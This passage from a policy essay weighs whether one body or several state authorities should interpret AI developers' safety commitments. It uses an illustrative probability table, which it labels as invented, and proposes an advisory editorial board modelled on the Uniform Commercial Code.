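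Supporters of a single interpreter can reply that small agencies are easier to capture than large ones. A state office with a few specialists may depend on a developer to explain the developer's own tests, while a well-funded central body could run those tests itself. They can add that a committee that meets in public and publishes its reasons, as the accounting committee does, is harder to influence quietly than a prosecutor who decides in private not to sue.

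The remaining argument is about mistakes. Suppose each authority has a 20 per cent chance of reading a clause about safeguards too leniently and a 10 per cent chance of reading it too strictly, and a developer builds one set of safeguards to satisfy the strictest authority. With three authorities that err independently, the safeguards are too weak only if all three are too lenient, a chance of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. They are too strict if even one authority is too strict, a chance of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 27 per cent.

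| | One reader | Three independent readers |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards too weak | 20% | 0.8% |
| Safeguards too strict | 10% | 27% |

Having several bodies interpret a commitment therefore protects the public very well against a mistake that is too lenient, but exposes developers to more mistakes that are too strict. People who fear a catastrophe more than a delayed product should accept that tradeoff, but those who think over-regulation would hold back medical research or leave defenders without good tools against hackers might not.

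The figures are invented, and the readers would probably be less independent than assumed here. New York and Illinois copied California's definitions, many of the same experts advised legislators in several places, and a busy official may adopt the first ruling that appears. If all three readers made the same mistakes, the second column would be identical to the first. The protection also disappears where a developer can behave differently in each place, as it can with incident reports.

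A single interpreter could correct its errors, for example by reviewing its readings every year, but only if it noticed them. A bad interpretation of an accounting rule shows up in published figures that thousands of investors study, while a lenient reading of "adequate" in a safety commitment might go unnoticed until a safeguard failed.

A shared body could publish advisory interpretations, a middle option between one binding interpreter and none. American states have each enacted most of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales, loans and similar transactions, and each state's courts interpret it for themselves. A Permanent Editorial Board of lawyers and scholars publishes commentaries on disputed passages, which judges often find persuasive but don't have to follow. California, New York and Illinois could set up a similar board without waiting for Congress, and it could start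 with the definition of catastrophic risk they already share.
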